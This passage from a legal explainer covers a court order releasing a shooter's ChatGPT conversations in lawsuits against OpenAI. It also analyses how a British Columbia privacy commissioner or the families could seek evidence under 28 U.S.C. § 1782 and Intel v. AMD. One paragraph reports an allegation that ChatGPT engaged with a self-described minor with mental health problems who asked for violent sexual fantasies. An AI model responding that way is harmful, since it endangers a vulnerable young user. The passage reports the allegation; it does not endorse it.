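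The plaintiffs had themselves asked for some redactions. Corley agreed to hold back passages containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, because publishing them could help another attacker. She gave the parties 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing those passages under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that "a central issue in these cases" was how ChatGPT replied to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged response to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

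The rest of the documents were due for release on 8 December. OpenAI could still ask Corley or the appeals court to delay the release, because an appeal would be of little use once the public had read them.

The order concerns who may read the messages. Corley has not found that OpenAI was negligent, that ChatGPT was defective or that a warning would have prevented the attack, and the plaintiffs have the burden of proving those claims. The release will cover only the conversations in the court's files. People will be able to judge how alarming the shooter's messages were, but they will not see what OpenAI's investigators wrote about them or learn why its leaders decided against calling the police. Those records will stay between the parties until somebody files them in court, and OpenAI could ask to seal them too, perhaps with more specific reasons.

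### Asking an American court for evidence alone

A province can get help from an American judge without suing in the United States. Under a federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, a court can order a person or company in its district to testify or produce documents "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". The foreign tribunal or anyone with an interest in the proceeding can ask for the order. American rules on privilege apply, so OpenAI could withhold its lawyers' confidential advice.

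The US Supreme Court explained the law in *Intel v. AMD* (2004), which also involved a regulator and a California technology company. AMD, a chipmaker, complained to the European Commission that its rival Intel was abusing its market power. It then asked the federal court in Northern California for documents that Intel had produced in another American lawsuit. Intel objected that the Commission was an investigator, not a tribunal.

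The Court disagreed, because the Commission could make a binding decision that European courts would review. The Commission did not need to have reached that stage, as long as a decision was within reasonable contemplation. British Columbia's privacy commissioner can also make binding orders after an investigation, and the province's courts can review them, so an American judge would probably accept that he counts as a tribunal. The law does not exclude provincial tribunals. In 2022 the Supreme Court limited it to bodies that exercise governmental authority, which the commissioner does.

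The judge may refuse even if the commissioner qualifies. The Court in *Intel* gave judges four factors to consider, and some support the commissioner's request while others weigh against it.

A judge considers whether the company is already taking part in the foreign proceeding, since a tribunal can usually order its own participants to produce evidence. This factor counts against the commissioner, who is investigating OpenAI and has already ordered it to produce documents. He could answer that he has no practical way to enforce the order in San Francisco. OpenAI would reply that it has not defied him and is waiting for a court in British Columbia to decide whether the order is lawful.

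The judge also considers the nature of the tribunal and whether it wants American help. The commissioner would do much better on this factor than AMD, which was asking for documents that the European Commission had said it did not want. An application from the commissioner himself would show that he wanted the evidence.

Under the third factor, the judge asks whether the applicant is trying to get around limits on gathering evidence in its own country. This would be OpenAI's best argument for now. If the British Columbia court found that the commissioner had demanded more than privacy law allows, an American order for the same documents would defeat that ruling. A judge in San Francisco might sensibly wait for the British Columbia court's decision.

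Finally, the request must not be too intrusive or burdensome. The commissioner could ask for OpenAI's written policy on dangerous users and its review file on a single account, both of which the company could find quickly. The court would be much less likely to grant a demand for every flagged conversation in Canada.

The outcome can depend on the judge's discretion. AMD won in the Supreme Court in *Intel*, but got nothing when the case returned to the trial court. The commissioner's application would be strongest if he first won in British Columbia and OpenAI still refused to comply. An American order would then give him the enforcement power he lacks, without letting him escape any limit a Canadian court had set. That could be years away, because his case in British Columbia is still pending.

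The law would be useful sooner to people suing in British Columbia, because a court is plainly a tribunal. If Corley sent the families' cases there, the families could ask a judge in San Francisco to make former OpenAI employees testify. Those employees would not be parties to the Canadian lawsuits, and a court in British Columbia could not compel them to testify, so the first *Intel* factor would favour the families. Gebala's family could already try this for the lawsuit it filed in British Columbia, if that case is still active.
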